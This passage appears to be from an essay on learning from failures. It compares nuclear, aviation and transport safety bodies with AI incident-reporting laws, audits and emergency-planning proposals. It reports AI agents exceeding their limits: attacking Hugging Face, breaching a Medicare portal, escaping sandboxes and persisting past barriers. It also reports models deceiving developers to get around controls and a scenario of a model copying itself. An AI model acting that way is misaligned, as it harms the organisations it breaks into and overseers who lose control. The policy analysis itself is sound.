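American nuclear operators, transport companies and pilots all deal with outside bodies that collect lessons from failures and pass them on. Such a body can outlast the employees who saw a failure, and it learns from many companies at once, which helps with events that any one company rarely experiences. But it also has to get those lessons back into companies. The coal mines around Moura had an outside archive, and it did little to help the men working there in 1994.

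### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

On 28 March 1979 a valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread what was happening and cut the flow of emergency water, and about half the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there had also cut the emergency water, but they found the fault in time. Nobody had passed a clear warning to the operators at Three Mile Island.

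Before the end of 1979 the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), partly so that plants would learn about each other's close calls. Every company that runs an American power reactor belongs to it. INPO picks out the most important events at all the plants, sends the plants reports with recommendations, and later checks whether each plant has acted on them. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other plants inspects and grades each plant.

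INPO shares the grades with the industry's leaders but not with the public. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes a yearly meeting where chief executives learned how their plants compared, and none of them wanted to come last in front of the others. The title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end nuclear power for all of them. The industry's mutual insurer also takes the grades into account.

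Pressure from peers was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the owner's directors bluntly how badly the plant was run, and the top executives soon left. So the industry's self-policing worked partly because a regulator could close a plant that ignored INPO.

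Meltdowns are too rare to show how much INPO has achieved, so people look at more frequent events. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the 2000s. Between 1980 and 2000, the reactors' output rose from about 56 to 88 per cent of what they could have produced running constantly. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and every operator joined INPO, which leaves no outsiders for comparison. The economist Catherine Hausman found another cause in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014). About half the reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to independent power companies, and on most measures safety improved after the sale. Owners also had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns, because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down.

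INPO has missed things too. In 2002, when INPO had existed for more than twenty years, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel and left only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure.

### An investigator that keeps a list

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States and many serious ones on railways, roads and water. It decides on a probable cause and recommends changes. It can demand evidence but cannot fine or regulate anyone. The law bars the board's report as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but lawyers can use the facts its investigators collect.

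Airlines and manufacturers take part in the fact-finding because they know their own equipment best, but they also have an interest in the result. The RAND report *Safety in the Skies* criticised this arrangement as a conflict of interest.

After making a recommendation, the NTSB publishes whether the recipient has responded acceptably, and it keeps the recommendation open until it is satisfied or gives up. In 1969 two commuter trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, and the board called for systems that would stop a train automatically when its driver made a mistake. It kept asking for decades. Congress made the systems compulsory in 2008, after a collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020, 51 years after the Darien collision. Hardly anyone who worked on that case can still have been at the board by then, but the board had not forgotten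 it. But it could not make the railways act, and people died in the meantime in accidents the systems could have prevented.

According to the NTSB, recipients have adopted more than 80 per cent of its recommendations. This is a better record than most archives of lessons have, but it doesn't measure how many accidents the board has prevented. Some recipients would have made the changes anyway, and a board could raise its adoption rate by asking for less. Flying has become much safer since the board's creation in 1967, but engines, navigation and training have also improved.

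### Reports from people who got away with it

On 1 December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. The plane hit a ridge, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instruction in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

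The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme in 1975 to collect such reports. Pilots had good reason not to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in August that year the FAA agreed that NASA, which had no power over them, would collect the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System started work in April 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can submit reports, and NASA's analysts may phone them for details. The analysts then remove anything that identifies whoever made the report, add reports to a public database and warn the FAA or airlines about urgent hazards.

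People who report also get limited immunity, which rewards them for admitting mistakes without protecting the reckless. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA may still record a violation but will not fine her or suspend her licence. The immunity does not cover crimes, accidents or anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

The system receives around 100,000 reports a year. Because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports of one hazard may mean that the hazard has become more common or only that more people are reporting it. The reports can therefore show that a hazard exists, but not how often it occurs. Nobody can count the crashes the system has prevented.

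### What AI developers must report

California already requires developers to report some AI incidents, and New York will from 1 January 2027. The European Union's main law on AI, the AI Act, also requires reporting. The European Commission (2025) confirms in draft guidance that, under Article 55, companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to its AI Office. A voluntary code sets out how companies can comply.

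The table draws on California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). The two shortest European deadlines come from *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of models with systemic risk that sign the code |
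| What | Catastrophic harm; death or injury after a developer loses control of a model or someone gets at its weights; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | The same | Serious incidents, including deaths, cybersecurity breaches and serious harm to health, property or the environment |
| How soon | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
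| If lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate rule in these deadlines |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| Who else may read it | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Other government bodies, at the office's discretion | Not specified in these deadlines |

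(A model's weights are the numbers that it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run a copy.)

The Californian law did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls that a mistake. Nobody died or was injured, and the losses were far below $1 billion. The law also requires a report if a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York copied the definition, so its law has the same gap.

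California's yearly review of the law may not close this gap. The state's technology department must advise on whether to update three definitions, but these determine which models and companies the law covers, not what counts as an incident. New York's office can recommend any change to that state's law, but its first report isn't due until 2028.

Near misses are almost entirely absent from all three sets of rules. The European code defines the term, but its deadlines are for serious incidents that have happened. By that standard, the TWA crash would have qualified for a report but the United crew's escape would not.

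Deadlines also start only when a company discovers an incident or has reason to suspect one. OpenAI took between six and eleven weeks to find its breach of Australia's Medicare portal. Such a rule would not have made it look sooner, and at worst rewards a company for not looking. As a remedy, OpenAI wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that "could" break through another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That wording would cover near misses, but the passage Engadget quotes does not mention reporting them.

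### Where the reports go

According to the California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have sent incident reports to the Attorney General. The final law sends them to the Office of Emergency Services, while only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. The FAA similarly separated reporting from enforcement when it let NASA collect pilots' reports, but the separation in SB 53 is much weaker. The office may pass reports to other state agencies, and the law gives no immunity to a company that sends one.

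Companies and members of the public submit reports through a confidential website, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. People can't obtain the reports through public records requests, and even legislators may receive versions that omit what companies regard as trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). The public will get a yearly summary with anonymised totals. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, so in December 2026 there is still no official count.

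INPO is secretive too, but it tells the other operators what went wrong. California's law has no procedure for sharing one developer's lessons with the others, and anonymised totals will not help an engineer decide how to secure a sandbox. The state may end up with the country's best archive of AI incidents but no way to get its lessons to the developers who need them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* makes a similar criticism, that it is unclear what consequences the reports will have.

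Another part of the law may do more to prevent forgetting. A large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped its promise to test fine-tuned models and did not list the change in its log. If it did the same today and the change counted as material, it would have to publish a justification. A developer must also follow its own framework. The penalty for breaking either rule is at most $1 million, about what OpenAI was spending every two days in October to search its old records. Publicity will therefore probably be a stronger incentive than the fine.

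The Californian law also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Developers may not punish them for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, which reach directors every quarter. These rules could help when managers don't know what their staff know, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. But an engineer on another team who finds a problem has to rely on older laws, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 doesn't protect outside evaluators from retaliation. New York's law has no such provisions, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists whistleblower protection among the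 commitments of companies that sign the European code.

Public databases collect cases the laws leave out. The AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gather them largely from the press. Anyone can search these databases, including engineers at rival companies. But they can hold only what somebody has made public, so they would have had nothing on the Medicare breach until three months after it happened. Newspaper articles also rarely have enough technical detail to help prevent a repeat.

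### Investigators, evaluators and auditors

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, conducted with a researcher from Redwood, is the closest AI has come to an NTSB investigation. Unlike the NTSB, METR cannot demand evidence, so it relied on access to OpenAI's records. The inquiry also left out the earlier training incidents, which an investigator would examine to learn why six weeks of warnings had no effect. METR has no formal way to make OpenAI respond to its recommendations.

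Developers have since promised outsiders more regular access. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this, and in November OpenAI let in the first four organisations. People who work on site can see a precaution disappear, while an investigator who arrives after an accident can only reconstruct what happened. However, they are there at the company's invitation, which it can presumably withdraw.

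Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose making such checks more formal. Auditors would use confidential information to verify a developer's safety claims, and would examine how the company makes decisions as well as how its models behave. There would be four levels of assurance. At the lowest, about the best anyone does now, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, the recommended next goal for leading developers, auditors see more and take less on trust. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out the top two levels.

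Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to list the assumptions behind each conclusion and withdraw the conclusion automatically once those assumptions stop being true. For example, if an auditor had certified a sandbox on the assumption that models stop when they meet a barrier, the certificate would have lapsed as soon as OpenAI had a model that kept trying.

Auditors whom a company chooses and pays may be reluctant to upset it. The proposal therefore includes disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American accountants. Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that would benefit from more auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the four organisations now inside OpenAI. Their interest in the outcome is a reason to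 read the recommendations with some care, though they are also the people who know how much access evaluators currently get.

SB 53 as passed doesn't require audits, although an earlier draft would have required them annually from 2030. Illinois has taken up audits in its own bill, SB 315. The federal government has preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. No court can enforce it. INPO membership also began as voluntary, but Peach Bottom's owner faced a regulator that could close the plant, and no regulator with that kind of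 power backs the accord.

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, comes closest to INPO's exchange of event reports. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. This would cover events like a Google model's break-in at three companies in May 2026. But the Forum doesn't inspect its members to check whether they have acted on what they learn, and INPO's founders thought that circulating reports would not be enough on its own.

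| | Independence | Access | Protection for those who report | Near misses | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Belongs to the operators | Inside every plant | Grades stay within the industry | Yes | Inspectors return about every two years |
| NTSB | Federal agency that regulates nobody | Can demand evidence | Its reports are barred from damages suits | Some | Public status for each recommendation |
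| Aviation reporting system | NASA, which can't punish pilots | What people send | Anonymity and limited immunity | Its main purpose | Warnings, with no power to enforce them |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | State offices | What developers and the public send | Reports stay confidential; California protects some staff | Very few | No procedure for checking that a fix lasts |
| EU code | AI Office | Reports, and some documents on request | A report is no admission of guilt | Defined, but without a deadline | Updates until the company has adopted corrections |
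| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Outside bodies, there by invitation | On site, with staff interviews | Depends on the contract | Possible | Depends on the contract |

The European code has the best follow-up of the AI rules. A company must update its report at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. An incident counts as resolved once the company has adopted corrective measures. The coal mines also adopted corrective measures, but protection there started to weaken about two years later. INPO's inspectors return about every two years, whereas nothing in the AI laws requires anyone to check after two years that a correction is still in place. Companies that follow the code may also discard their records of an incident after five years, which is a short time to keep records of a rare event.

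### Why companies keep quiet

A company that describes its failures frankly helps anyone who wants to sue it. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, but it doesn't stop a court from ordering a company to hand over its own copy. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. Companies preparing to sell shares have another reason to be cautious, since a bad incident can lower the price.

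Immunity from lawsuits would make companies more candid, but it would also give them less reason to prevent harm. That reason is already too weak for a company that can't pay for the harm it might do. Aviation deals with this by protecting reports without extending the protection to accidents. Similarly, an AI developer could get credit for promptly admitting that an agent had escaped its sandbox but remain liable for any damage the agent did. Brundage and colleagues propose narrower legal protection for auditors and safety researchers who follow good practice, designed to avoid a gap in liability.

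Stock listings can also force companies to disclose information. Before Anthropic wrote its prospectus, outsiders had to estimate its headcount from online profiles. But investors want to know about risks to their money, and a company can satisfy them without saying much about risks to other people.

Secrecy sometimes protects the public. A detailed account of how agents escaped a sandbox could help a criminal escape from a similar one, and a future model with internet access could read it too. This is a good reason to delay publishing the details until everyone has fixed the weakness, but not to keep them from other developers, who probably have the same weakness.

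Disclosure also helps rivals, who can learn from an incident without suffering the bad publicity. OpenAI took the bad publicity for the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic responded to the news by searching its own records, where it found three incidents. If every company waits for others to disclose first, they all learn less. This was less of a problem for electricity companies in 1979, because most had a regional monopoly and lost no customers by helping a plant in another state. AI developers compete for the same customers, so a copy of INPO would start at a disadvantage.

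AI developers are still exposed to each other's failures. Suppose five developers are equally likely to cause a disaster that would bring severe restrictions on the whole industry. Four-fifths of each company's risk of being restricted then comes from its competitors, and it can't reduce that share of the risk by improving only its own safety. Each would still prefer the others to pay for the improvement. The nuclear companies overcame this problem with help from an insurer and a regulator, and because they had just seen a reactor melt down.

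### Plans for a disaster that no company can stop alone

An outside body could also hold plans for the next emergency. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that developers' policies focus on preventing disasters and neglect how companies and governments would coordinate if prevention failed. They would be discussing this for the first time during a crisis.

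He proposes a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel with changing members would write a set of scenarios, such as a model that has copied itself to outside computers but hasn't managed to improve itself. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan for every scenario that concerned them, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and point out gaps. The scenarios could be shared widely, while access to the plans stayed restricted.

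A developer might, for example, count on its cloud provider to cut off a runaway model within an hour, while the provider planned to wait for a court order. Each plan makes sense by itself, so nobody would notice the conflict until someone compared them. The registry would also record the reasoning behind each plan, so that it wasn't lost when the two or three people who wrote the plan left.

Mengesha thinks companies underinvest in this kind of preparation because they pay for it themselves while everyone benefits. Companies also like to keep their intentions vague, since a published trigger limits what managers can do later. He therefore suggests rewards for good plans, such as lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and bonds that a company would forfeit if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. The bonds would have to be large, because if stopping a model cost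 a company $300 million in lost sales, forfeiting a $50 million bond would be cheaper.

Mengesha supports the idea with experiments on climate cooperation, in which people had to contribute enough money between them to avoid a shared loss. Cooperation collapsed when they didn't know how much was enough. Mengesha argues that each person became less confident that the others would pay. A registry would help with that by showing what others intended to do, but it would not show where the danger began, which was what the participants didn't know. The experiments therefore give his proposal only indirect support.

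Mengesha acknowledges that the registry could fail in several ways. Companies might file impressive plans that they could not or did not intend to carry out, or feel prepared just because they had filed a plan. The panel might choose the wrong scenarios, or companies might persuade it to leave out awkward ones. He would start small, with a few scenarios, some willing companies, a body to review the plans and regular tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an emergency. The exercises may be the most valuable part, since they would expose plans that nobody could carry out, and OpenAI no longer promises such exercises in its published frameworks.
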